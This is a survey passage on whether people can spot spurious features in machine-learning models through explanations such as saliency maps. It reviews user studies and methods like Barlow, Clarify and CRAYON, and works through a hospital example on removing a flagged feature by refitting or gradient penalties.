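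A cue is harder to show when it is missing from the image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to recognise cars by a white square in the corner. It was 98.0% accurate on test images with the square and 63.0% accurate on those without it. When the square was present, the gradient map peaked in that corner 96% of the time and the Grad-CAM map always did. When it was absent, the figures were 56% and 92%. Even when the map peaks in the right place on an image without the square, a person sees a highlighted patch of ordinary background and has to guess why it is highlighted.

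In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch and often misclassified sheep without the patch as cows. A map of the image regions behind such a prediction can't show the patch, because the image doesn't contain it. The paper's method instead finds the training images that most influenced the mistake and highlights the influential regions in those, where the patch stands out.

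Highlights can also wrongly suggest that a model relies on a feature. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted one of three signals in X-rays and photographs of dogs (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background). They counted a model as faulty only if adding the signal switched its answer to the class linked to that signal more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time. On hand X-rays with the tag, maps of the faulty model scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that marks only the tag. Maps of the sound model, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A developer who saw only the second set could easily conclude that the sound model relied on the tag. No highlighting method reliably revealed the blur, which has no outline to mark.

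The same ambiguity appears in audio. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), highlights located a planted cough with an AUC of 0.92 when the model relied on coughs to recognise emotion, but they also gave the cough some importance when the model had been trained on clean recordings. The paper considers this reasonable, since the unfamiliar noise probably did affect that model's scores a little. *Feature salience* (2026) goes further, arguing from tests with watermarks and image lightness that explanations depend more on how conspicuous a feature is than on how informative it is for the task.

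### Whether people notice

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers at a company that sells software for recognising animals. The testers saw pictures of dogs, a model's predictions and one kind of map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With three kinds of map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for the model that relied on backgrounds.

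That is a partial success for two of the three maps. Most testers also said that the faulty model's map did not highlight the part they expected, yet some of them still recommended the model. They more firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, and mostly gave its wrong predictions as their reason. Wrong predictions persuaded people more than strange maps did, but Adebayo and colleagues point out that this may be specific to dogs, since people who know the breeds can check the labels.

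The 2022 study tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves. One group learned beforehand which spurious signals the model might use. The study also included people who saw the model's predictions without an explanation. The table gives the median rating on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Display | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
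|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who saw any of the explanations without a warning rated the faulty model 3, meaning they hesitated but did not reject it. Only people who had both a warning and a score for named concepts rejected it. To compute a concept's score, a developer collects examples of the concept, finds the direction in the network's internal activity that distinguishes them, and measures how much moving in that direction raises the model's score for a class. A person who has been warned that the model may rely on a hospital tag can then look up "tag" in a chart. But this only works if the developer already suspects the tag. Adebayo and colleagues could not tell sound models from faulty ones when they compared them on ordinary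 medical concepts alone.

The largest of these studies, published in JAMA in 2023 by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan, involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The Hospitalist reports that each clinician used patients' symptoms, examinations, laboratory results and chest X-rays to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was present in patients with acute respiratory failure. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the model's predictions and 231 to see no explanations.

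Each clinician first judged two patients without a model, then six with one. Miliard writes in *JAMA research* that three of the six came with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps marked signs of age such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Accuracy without a model was 73%, and the table shows changes from that figure in percentage points.

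| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by eleven points, and the heatmaps recovered about two of them. The clinicians lost accuracy mainly by diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faults obvious, with heatmaps that lit up areas unrelated to the disease, and had expected clinicians to notice. The study was an online survey that asked people to diagnose patients rather than inspect a model, so it is a better guide to what happens when a hospital relies on busy doctors to catch faults than to what a doctor could find in a careful review before the model goes into use.

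*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a smaller study with a similar result, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a highlight map raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that could easily be due to chance.

Some recent user studies do not test whether people can detect a faulty model. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave them enough information and whether they trusted the classification. High trust ratings would be a bad result if the model were faulty. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* comes closer to testing whether people notice faults, because it gave physicians shuffled explanations without telling them. But it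 covered only 10 cases, and the planted fault was in the explanation, not the model.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a general warning helped people resist a model's errors in experiments on classifying fictitious tissue samples. But such a warning doesn't tell people which feature to flag. In the 2022 study, even people who knew the possible signals gave the faulty model a 4 when they saw only its predictions.

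### Two more favourable studies

People do better when someone has already gathered the evidence about one feature. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduces Barlow, a tool that looks for internal features that separate the images a model gets wrong from those it gets right. It takes these features from a network whose units are unusually easy to visualise. For each feature, it shows the images that activate it most, heatmaps of the relevant region, and copies of the images altered to exaggerate the feature.

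For example, 20.9% of the images that a standard network labelled "Rhodesian Ridgeback", a breed of dog, showed something else. Among images where one feature was weak, the share rose to 31.8%. The pictures made it fairly clear that this feature was a dog collar.

Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft each spent an hour using Barlow to examine two groups of images. All could describe the features in at least one group, and ten could in both. Several found spurious correlations that surprised them, such as a model's use of what one called a "hair detector" to recognize seat belts. But Singla and colleagues had picked the first group from those with easily described features, and they didn't include a sound model for comparison. The study shows that practitioners could interpret the display and think of repairs, but not how often they missed a fault or saw one that wasn't there.

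Barlow also depends on the model making mistakes. At hospital A, it would find that the model misses every patient who died and had no T in their note. If the staff had put T in the notes of all the patients who died and nobody else, the model would make no mistakes at A, so Barlow would find nothing.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, removed this limitation by choosing the features that contribute most to each class. They averaged each feature's activation over the images that the network assigned to the class, multiplied that average by the feature's weight in the final formula, and kept the top five features. They did this for 232 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which gave 1,160 pairs of a class and a feature. For each pair, five crowd workers looked at five images marked up as in Barlow and said whether the feature was part of the main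 object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, the workers placed 160 of the features outside the main object, and these affected 93 of the classes.

Each judgement was applied to many more images than the workers had seen. To check that this was reasonable, Singla and Feizi took the 65 images of the class that most activated each spurious feature, and asked other workers whether the five with the highest activation and the five with the lowest showed the same thing. For 152 of the 160 features, most workers said yes.

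They also checked whether an ordinary network depended on these regions. The network was 95.4% accurate on pictures of drakes. Adding noise to a spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding noise to parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

The Salient ImageNet workers had a much easier job than Jabbour's clinicians. The workers were asked about one feature at a time and saw five pictures that all showed it. The clinicians saw one patient at a time, along with the model's diagnosis, and were not asked about the feature. Adebayo and colleagues' testers had to use what they noticed to judge the whole model, and they might still think a model was worth selling even if it used a bad feature.

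Adebayo and colleagues planted the faults in their study, so they knew when people had missed one. Singla and Feizi could not know this, because nobody knows how many spurious features ImageNet contains. They found more at the fourth and fifth ranks of importance than higher up, so there are probably others further down the list that no worker saw. They also warn that their method may miss signals with no location, such as a person's gender or race. Their rule counts anything outside the object as spurious, including water behind a drake, even if nearly every future photograph of a drake will contain water.

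### What the viewer has to know already

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) argues that an explanation can reveal a model's errors only to someone who already knows something about the task. A program computes the explanation from the model alone. So once the model and the case are fixed, the explanation adds no information about the right answer or about whether the prediction is wrong. A person who has seen the prediction and has no knowledge of their own therefore can't learn anything more from the explanation about whether the prediction is wrong. The proof assumes that the model's prediction already makes the best use of what the model has learned.

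Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who sorts texts by topic but knows no human language. If a display highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string of symbols with sports, but not whether the model is right to do so.

They describe two kinds of knowledge that would help, relevance (whether a feature should matter at all) and mechanism (how it should matter). T should not matter at all, so highlighting it is enough to expose the problem. Asthma should matter, but the model uses it in the wrong way, so the display has to show the direction of its effect, as a signed weight or a risk curve does.

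An experiment with 242 people gives some support to the argument, though Chen and colleagues say it does not directly test the theorems. Participants used age and education, with help from a made-up model, to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They agreed with the model 70.6% of the time when the features were labeled "A" and "B", compared with 54.3% when they could see what the features were.

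Another comparison kept the predictions the same and changed only the highlighted feature. The 70 participants who expected education to matter more than age, and both to raise income, agreed with the model 90.7% of the time when the display highlighted education. When it highlighted age, a reason that pointed in the wrong direction, they still agreed 83.6% of the time. A bad reason made them only slightly less likely to accept an answer they found plausible. The clinicians in Jabbour's study presumably knew that bone density is no sign of pneumonia, so knowledge of the task is necessary but may not be enough.

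The theorem does not rule out helping people who know less by adding information about the correct labels to the display. Barlow does this by showing the error rate for each group of images. *UNMASK* (2026) does it automatically for text. For each surface cue linked with a label, it takes the texts whose correct label is different and tests whether the model predicts the linked label more often with the cue than without it. Among the patients who survived at hospital A, the model with T and S predicts death for everyone with T in the note and for nobody without it, so the test would flag T. But a model that used only S would give the same result for S, so a person still has to judge whether the cue is legitimate.

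Chen and colleagues suggest telling people how accurate the model is when a given word is important. At hospital A, a clinician would read that the model is right in 90% of the notes that contain T. This is true, and it would make T look dependable.

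## Asking for flags, and how accurate the answers are

A clinician who has seen that the model relies on T still has to report this in a form the developer can use. The form limits what the clinician can convey, and some questions are much easier to answer correctly than others.

### Four forms of flag

| Form of flag | Effort | What it tells the developer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
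| Keep or remove a named feature | A few seconds; one answer covers every case | Whether the model should use the feature at all | How the model should use a feature that it keeps |
| Mark a region of an image | Quick for a rough box, slow for an exact outline, and new work for each image | Where the evidence is in that image | Whether the same applies to other images |
| Answer yes or no to a highlight | One short answer per image | Whether the model relied on the right region | After a "no", which region it should use instead |
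| Describe the fault in words | A few minutes for a whole dataset | What the model's mistakes have in common | Exactly which cases the words apply to |

Even yes-or-no answers can be enough to make a model rely less on a spurious feature. Lee, Payani and Chau (2024), in *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations*, collected such answers from 5,893 crowd workers for a system called CRAYON. One test used the Waterbirds pictures, in which an ordinary network relies on the background. Two workers saw each training image with the network's highlight and answered "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" CRAYON approved the highlight if both said yes, rejected it if both said no, and ignored the answers if they disagreed. It then retrained the network to rely on regions like the approved ones and avoid the rejected ones. Worst-group accuracy rose from 28.4% to 72.3%,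 or to 69.7% with answers on only about 500 of the 4,795 images.

The "yes" answers helped more than the "no" answers. Worst-group accuracy was 67.4% with the "yes" answers alone and 46.6% with the "no" answers alone. A "yes" identifies a region that the network should use, while a "no" only rules one out. So it seems worth asking people what a model gets right as well as what it gets wrong.

CRAYON also did better than methods that used exact outlines of the birds (54.0% to 64.6%) or boxes around them (66.4%). Each method used its information differently, so this doesn't mean that a yes-or-no answer contains more information than an outline. Lee, Payani and Chau suspect that the other methods lost accuracy because they forced a network's smoothly varying highlights to match outlines with hard edges.

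In a variant, workers judged the network's internal units instead. They saw three image patches for each unit and said whether each patch was on the bird. CRAYON deleted the 1,034 units for which most answers were "no", about half the layer. This brought worst-group accuracy to 69.0%, and combining the two kinds of answer brought it to 76.0%.

The workers had an easy question because they only had to say where the highlight was. Lee, Payani and Chau had already decided that the bird was a legitimate predictor and the background was not.

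### Clarify

Describing a fault takes more thought, but people can do it without a list of candidate features. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) lets people correct an image classifier by completing the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it."

1. Clarify displays images of one class, with the model's correct answers on one side and its mistakes on the other. In a demonstration, a model that should recognise squares gets the blue ones right and the red ones wrong.
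2. The user completes the sentence with a word or phrase, such as "red".
3. A network called CLIP, which has learned to match pictures with text, turns each image I and the phrase P into lists of numbers, e(I) and e(P). Clarify measures how well they match by the cosine of the angle between them, e(I)·e(P) / (‖e(I)‖ ‖e(P)‖). It treats every image above a threshold as having the feature.
4. Clarify shows the user this split and an error score, 2 × (a − 0.5). Here a is the best accuracy with which a threshold can separate the model's mistakes from its correct answers, giving both sides equal weight. A useless phrase scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The user can then try other phrases.
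5. Clarify splits the training images of that class in the same way, into D₁ and D₂. It retrains the last layer of the model to minimise max(L(D₁), L(D₂)), where L is the average error on a group. Whichever group is doing worse gets the weight, so the model can no longer do well by handling only blue squares.

The last step resembles the method that Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds, but it uses one phrase instead of group labels on thousands of images.

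As with UNMASK, a pattern in the model's mistakes doesn't prove that the feature behind it is spurious. If the model at hospital A used only S, a clinician's accurate description of its mistakes would make it rely less on a legitimate predictor. The requested sentence is about where the model fails, which doesn't always show what it should ignore.

Lee, Lam and colleagues tested Clarify on 26 people recruited online. The participants had some programming experience but didn't need to know anything about machine learning. They worked with two datasets, Waterbirds and a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a spurious sign of blond hair, and spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each. The paper reports that the participants' descriptions raised worst-group accuracy by 17.1% on average. It doesn't say which baseline this is measured against, and the choice makes a large difference.

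| Training method | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: average | Blond hair: worst group | Blond hair: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Ordinary, with classes given equal weight | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Clarify, mean over users | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best user | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Method with a group label on every image | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

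The mean gain over ordinary training was 6.4 points on Waterbirds and 52.6 points on blond hair. Compared with the second row, it was 21.2 and 17.9 points. With a few minutes' work, the best user did about as well as the method that needs a label on every image. On Waterbirds, however, the average user's correction lowered overall accuracy by almost 12 points.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. They are based on the phrase from each participant that gave the highest worst-group accuracy, and a developer can't identify that phrase without the group labels that Clarify is supposed to replace. The error score is available without those labels, but the phrase with the best error score is often a different one. Some of the phrases with the best results on blond hair, such as "smiles" and "white backgrounds", have no obvious connection with the known fault. Part of the gain may therefore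 come from the retraining method, and a comparison with random phrases would show how much.

Many participants found the known faults. "Forest" and "men" were common answers, which describe waterbirds on land and blond men, two groups that are rare in the training data. Others noticed that the model often missed people with darker blond or bleached hair. Lee, Lam and colleagues count this as a newly discovered spurious correlation, but dark blond hair could simply be hard to classify. Some participants gave useless answers, such as "the model is wrong", or noticed only large objects. The method also needs CLIP to recognise what the phrase describes, which limits its use on medical images.

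For ImageNet, the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves. A program first narrowed the 1,000 classes to 100 and suggested keywords for each. The researchers found 31 faults. The model recognised sliding doors inside buildings but missed every sliding door on a car, and it had trouble with red mushrooms and weasels in snow. Retraining raised average accuracy on the affected groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points. Both the search for faults and the test used ImageNet's validation images, so the gain on new photographs could be smaller.

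Lee, Lam and colleagues compared this with a program that chooses descriptions from the captions of misclassified images. Its top keywords picked out easier groups, on which the model was already 45.2% accurate, and retraining with them lowered that accuracy to 44.3%. Some keywords nearly repeated the name of the class, such as "goat" for bighorn sheep. People did clearly better here, though they had a program's suggestions to start from.

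### Reliable words that look wrong

People can only flag features that look wrong to them, and some reliable features look wrong. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained classifiers to tell five-star Amazon reviews from one-star ones. The word "problems" counted towards a positive review, and for car products the word "fit" counted towards a negative one. A sensible person would flag both as mistakes, because "problems" sounds negative and "fit" sounds positive.

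This happens because of when customers mention these things. Satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems". They expect a car part to fit, so they seldom mention it, whereas a customer whose part doesn't fit will complain. Suppose that 2% of satisfied customers and 6% of dissatisfied ones use the word "fit". Finding it triples the odds that a review is negative, even though the word sounds favourable. The same word can also suggest opposite opinions for different products. "Minutes" suggests a positive review for car products, which may "install in minutes", but a negative one for pet products, which may break within minutes.

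Qu and colleagues asked 300 people to judge such words. Each person saw four words and said whether each one pointed to a positive or negative review and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The study included only words whose removal significantly lowered a classifier's performance, so the right answer to the second question was always yes. Without help, people answered the first question correctly half the time. They answered both questions correctly in only 25% of cases, which is what guessing would achieve.

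Other groups had one or two of these displays:

- a pie chart of how many of the reviews containing the word were positive and how many were negative;
- 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word;
- common phrases containing the word, sorted by sentiment, with a few sample reviews for each.

The pie chart significantly improved people's judgement of both whether to use the word and its direction. The sample reviews alone did not significantly improve judgement of the direction, and the phrases alone fell just short of significantly improving judgement of whether to use the word. People did best when they saw the pie chart with either the reviews or the phrases. Those who saw only the pie chart were more likely to accept the word, but no better at giving valid examples of how reviewers use it. Qu and colleagues warn that such a display can persuade people to accept a feature without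 understanding it.

At hospital A, a pie chart would make T look dependable, since 90% of the patients with T in their notes died. The study contained no feature that people ought to reject, so we can't tell from it whether a display improves judgement or only makes people say yes more often. Phrases or sample notes are a better safeguard, because a clinician who reads T in context can see that it is boilerplate.

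Whether a flag is right also depends on where the classifier will be used. Suppose a company starts using its review classifier on emails to its complaints department. Few of those emails will say "no problems", so someone who flags the word "problems" would probably be right.

### Judging one word at a time

A developer could also show people how much each feature contributes to accuracy. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, studied how people use this information and whether it helps them.

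In the first experiment, 100 crowd workers judged whether 56 words were relevant to predicting if a film review was positive. For each word, they saw ten short extracts from reviews and two scores, supposedly the model's performance with and without the word. The scores were invented, so that the model sometimes appeared to do worse with a word like "amazing". The following equation describes the answers:

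log odds of "relevant" = −1.301 + 1.061 ΔS + 3.464 |P| − 0.621 ΔS |P|

ΔS is the improvement in the score from including the word, and |P| is how strongly positive or negative the word is according to a standard word list. Both are normalised. The strength of the word's sentiment had about three times the weight of the score improvement. The negative last term means that the score improvement influenced people more when the word was neutral. People tended to answer "not relevant" unless there was evidence to the contrary.

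In the second experiment, 25 people with some training in machine learning chose which words to remove from a real classifier trained on 400 film reviews. Each person saw 56 of the most informative words, one at a time, with the model's F1 on another 100 reviews with and without the word. If they rejected a word, the program removed it and retrained the model. On average, they rejected 28.3 of the 56. The model's performance on 2,500 new reviews did not change significantly, and the effect of any one person's choices looked largely random.

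The participants mostly didn't follow the scores. On average, they removed 28.3 of the 56 words. The scores counted against an average of 25.8 words, and people removed about 14.2 of those. If their choices had been unrelated to the scores, we would expect them to have removed about 13 (28.3 × 25.8 / 56).

Following the scores more closely wouldn't have been much safer. With 100 reviews, chance changes in a few predictions can decide whether a word appears to help or hurt. Each score also depends on which words the person has already removed. A choice can therefore work for those 100 reviews but be wrong for the whole dataset. Wu and colleagues simulated several rules for choosing features, including rules that used the scores, on different datasets and with different learning algorithms. None significantly improved performance on new data overall. In a few cases the choices helped a poor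 model, but it remained worse than models that nobody had edited.

Showing people the score has a more basic problem. If someone approves a word because its score is high, their answer adds no information to the data, so a developer who treats it as independent evidence is counting the same reviews twice.

This is strong evidence that asking people to sort ordinary words won't improve accuracy on the same kind of text. It is weaker evidence against flagging spurious features, because the new reviews came from the same source as the training reviews. In a similar test at hospital A, correctly flagging T would lower accuracy by ten points.

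### What giving feedback does to people

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) tested how correcting a model affects people's opinion of it, using a simulated system that detected objects in images. Giving feedback lowered people's trust in the system and their estimates of its accuracy, whether or not the system improved in response.

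The same researchers later found this effect with images but not with text (*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). People who adjusted boxes around objects again trusted the system less than people who didn't, and believing that the system was learning from them made no significant difference. But when people adjusted a list of the words that best identified a paragraph's topic, their trust did not fall. Although the system's accuracy never changed, participants in the image experiment thought it was getting worse over time, and those in the text experiments thought it was getting better.

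Honeycutt and colleagues expected people to see moving a box as correcting an error, and changing a list of words as bringing the model closer to their own view. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, since one used pictures and the other text. If it is right, questions about legitimacy may reduce trust less than questions with an obvious right answer. A hospital could also limit the loss of trust by asking a few clinicians to review the model before everyone else uses it.

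People's answers may also depend on the order in which they see a model's mistakes. After a run of good explanations, for example, someone might approve a bad one too easily. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested this on 713 people in two experiments. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with one face and a box that supposedly showed what a model had relied on. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. The model was fictitious, so the researchers could decide when it made mistakes.

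In the first experiment, the boxes were right 60% of the time overall, but for some people most of the errors came early and for others most came late. The order made little difference, and in all three groups people's final boxes covered about three quarters of the face on average. The clearest effect was on difficult images with a wrong box, where people who had seen most of the errors early kept 19% of the wrong box's area, compared with 24% in the other groups. In the second experiment, the model's accuracy changed between two sessions, supposedly because of an update. This had no effect on trust and at most a tiny effect on accuracy.

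The difficulty of the image mattered far more than the order. In the first experiment, people covered 88% of the face on easy images and 62% on difficult ones. The results are reassuring for long sessions of marking regions. They don't test judgement of legitimacy, though, because people only had to mark the face and didn't have to decide whether the model should use it. Order affected agreement only where the answer was hard to see, so its effect could be larger for questions about legitimacy.

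### When judges disagree

When two people judge the same features, the share of answers on which they agree can be misleading. If each flagged 10% of the features at random, they would still agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 90% agreement here gives a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. Researchers often treat values above about 0.6 or 0.7 as substantial agreement.

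People may disagree simply because they don't know what a feature means. Wang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, had 232 people audit features that language models proposed for text classifiers. They compared two methods of finding these features. In the older method, one language model both invents a concept and decides which texts have it. Their own method keeps a feature only if two language models from different companies largely agree on which texts have it.

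In one part of the audit, 194 people applied the features' definitions to sample texts, with at least three people per feature. The table shows the average kappa.

| Task | Who is compared | New method | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting sarcasm | People with each other | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Detecting sarcasm | People with a language model | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Recognising science and technology news | People with each other | 0.68 | 0.45 |
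| Recognising science and technology news | People with a language model | 0.84 | 0.43 |

A feature like "contains a final game score" is easy to check. Whether a text shows "mock sincerity" depends on the reader, so if someone flags that feature, the developer can't be sure which texts they had in mind. The new method's advantage seems to come largely from simple rules about wording. On the news task, five of its features required some interpretation, and the average kappa between people for those was only 0.39.

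The other 38 people rated whether each feature just restated the answer. One of the older method's features for recognising sports news was "mention of athlete or sports team". That is almost the same question as whether the text is sports news, so there is little point in asking whether a model should use it. The new method's features got better ratings on all ten tasks.

Neither part of the audit assessed whether a feature was legitimate. T would do well in both, because anyone can check whether a note contains it and it doesn't restate that the patient died. Clear definitions help people disagree usefully about legitimacy, but they don't settle it. Two clinicians who both know what "history of asthma" means may still disagree because one is thinking about forecasting and the other about whom to send home. A developer can discover this by asking for a short reason with each flag.

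Voting helps when people make mistakes independently, but it makes the answers less accurate when most people share a misconception. If the two CRAYON workers who judged each image were each wrong 10% of the time, independently of each other, they would disagree on 18% of images and both be wrong on 1%. After CRAYON discarded the disagreements, about 1.2% of the remaining answers would be wrong. In Qu and colleagues' group without displays, 25% of the judgements were right. If five people each had that chance of being right, a majority vote would be right only about 10% of the time.

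Developers also use language models as judges, for instance to flag features or label clinical notes, because they are much cheaper than a panel of people. Agreement between models is not a good substitute for agreement among people, because models that have learned from similar text may make the same mistakes. On the five features that required interpretation, Wang and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.75 between two language models, almost twice the figure for people.

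A language model can also be too similar to people. Qu and colleagues compared people's first impressions of 600 words with the outputs of BART, a language model from 2020, and found a correlation of 0.91. Such a model is therefore useful for predicting which features will confuse people and need more explanation. But if asked to judge features, it would presumably reject "problems" for the same bad reason as people. A current model might be able to explain why satisfied customers use the word, but it would still need to be given the information that a ward at hospital A uses a particular template.

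The studies with human judges all used familiar subjects, such as birds, faces, reviews and news. Laypeople can tell whether a highlight is on a bird, but only someone who knows how a hospital treats asthma or writes its notes can explain why a pattern appears in its records. For T, that person might be a ward clerk rather than a doctor. Machine-learning training doesn't provide this knowledge, and it didn't help Wu and colleagues' participants improve their models.

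### What to do with "not sure"

If a form offers only "use" and "don't use", people who are unsure have to guess, and their guesses are recorded as flags. Wu and colleagues' workers had no third option and leaned towards "not relevant", so some of their rejections may have reflected doubt. Qu and colleagues allowed "not sure" when they collected first impressions, and counted it as half a vote for each side.

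An answer of "not sure" can be a good reason to remove a feature. Suppose a clinician is unsure whether T will be useful at hospital B. Let q be the probability that T is unrelated to death there, and suppose that otherwise it matches the outcome 90% of the time, as at A. If the developer keeps T, the expected accuracy at B is 0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × q = 0.9 − 0.4q. If the developer removes T, accuracy is 0.8 either way. Removing T is therefore better whenever q is above 25%. If the clinician thinks the chances are even, the expected accuracy is 70% with T and 80% without it.

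For other features, doubt is a reason to keep them. If removing a feature would lose 25 points where its link holds and gain only 5 where it fails, removal would make sense only if q exceeded 25/30, or 83%. Asking people how likely a link is to hold at the new hospital may therefore be better than asking for a yes or a no, though none of these studies tested how well people can estimate that.

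## Changing the model in response to a flag

Once a clinician has flagged the template line T, the developer at hospital A has to stop the model from using it. There are five common ways to do this: deleting the feature and refitting the model, penalising the model for responding to the feature, adding copies of training cases with the feature altered, subtracting the feature from a network's internal activity, or reweighting the training cases so that the feature no longer predicts the outcome. All five can work when the flagged feature is the only problem, but they behave differently when the data contain a second feature that carries the same information.

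### Deleting the feature and refitting

Code each feature as +1 if it is in the note and −1 if it isn't. The model from the two-hospital example is then

log odds of death = 2.20 T + 1.39 S.

Deleting T and refitting leaves 1.39 S, which works equally well at both hospitals.

Suppose the template has a second line, U, which agrees with T in 95% of notes, whether or not the patient died. U is a proxy, a feature that can replace another because it carries much of the same information. It appears in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of the notes from patients who died and 14% of the notes from patients who survived.

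| Features available | Best weights | Accuracy at A | Accuracy at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, U and S | T 2.20, U 0, S 1.39 | 90% | 50% |
| U and S | U 1.82, S 1.39 | 86% | 50% |
| S only | S 1.39 | 80% | 80% |

While the model has T, U adds no information about death, so its best weight is zero and a clinician who looks at the weights has no reason to flag it. Once T is removed, the refitted model gives U a weight of ln(0.86/0.14) = 1.82. This is larger than the weight on S, so every prediction follows U. Acting on the flag has lowered accuracy at A from 90% to 86% without improving it at B. The developer might even take the drop at A as a sign that the correction worked.

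A second round of flags would catch U, which is now at the top of the list. The developer would also have succeeded by setting T's weight to zero without refitting, because U had no weight in the old model. But this fix is fragile, because developers usually fit models with a penalty on large weights. The penalty tends to spread weight over overlapping features, so U would probably have had some weight from the start. Deleting a feature without refitting can also ruin a model, as a later example shows.

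In a neural network, a developer can switch off internal units instead, as a text-classification system called FIND does.

### Penalising the gradient

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) left the flagged feature in the data and penalised the network for responding to it. They preferred this to deleting the feature because people's flags can be imprecise, and because a feature may be irrelevant in some cases and relevant in others.

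For each training case n and input d, let A_nd be 1 if someone has flagged that input in that case, and 0 otherwise. Let y_nk be 1 if case n belongs to class k, let ŷ_nk be the predicted probability of that class, and let θ be the network's weights. Training then minimises

L = −Σₙ Σₖ y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d [A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and the last is the usual penalty on large weights. The middle term, which is new, grows when a small change in a flagged input would change the log probabilities.

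In the hospital model with T and S, the derivative with respect to T is w_T(1 − 2p), where w_T is T's weight and p is the predicted risk. A flagged note therefore adds λ₁ w_T²(1 − 2p)² to the loss. When w_T = 2.20, this penalty is 4.32 λ₁ for a note with both T and S, and 0.71 λ₁ for a note with T but not S. Training can reduce both penalties by shrinking w_T. If λ₁ is very large, w_T goes to almost zero and the result is the same as deleting T, including the model's switch to U.

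The developer can't choose λ₁ by accuracy on held-out notes from A, because that would lead them to use no penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms have similar magnitudes. In their tests, setting λ₁ ten times too high or too low made little difference, but a much larger penalty made the network's predictions no better than guessing.

One test used handwritten digits with a grey square in a corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network scored 55%. With the squares flagged, it scored about 96%, as well as the same network does on normal digits. In another test, Ross and colleagues combined measurements of tumours with measurements of iris flowers. An ordinary network scored 92% on average, but only 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test cases. With those measurements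 flagged, removing them barely changed the network's accuracy.

In both tests the flags were complete and exact, because the researchers had introduced the fault themselves. In a simpler experiment with coloured squares, the network switched from one rule to another after flags on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. Fifty flagged images were enough when every training batch included some of them.

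The same penalty can produce alternative models when nobody has flagged a feature. The developer trains a model, trains another with a penalty for relying on the inputs the first used most, and repeats. An expert then chooses among models that are about equally accurate but rely on different inputs. On the tumour data, the later models relied less on the flowers and did better without them. At hospital A, this could bring U to a clinician's attention before anyone deployed a model that used it.

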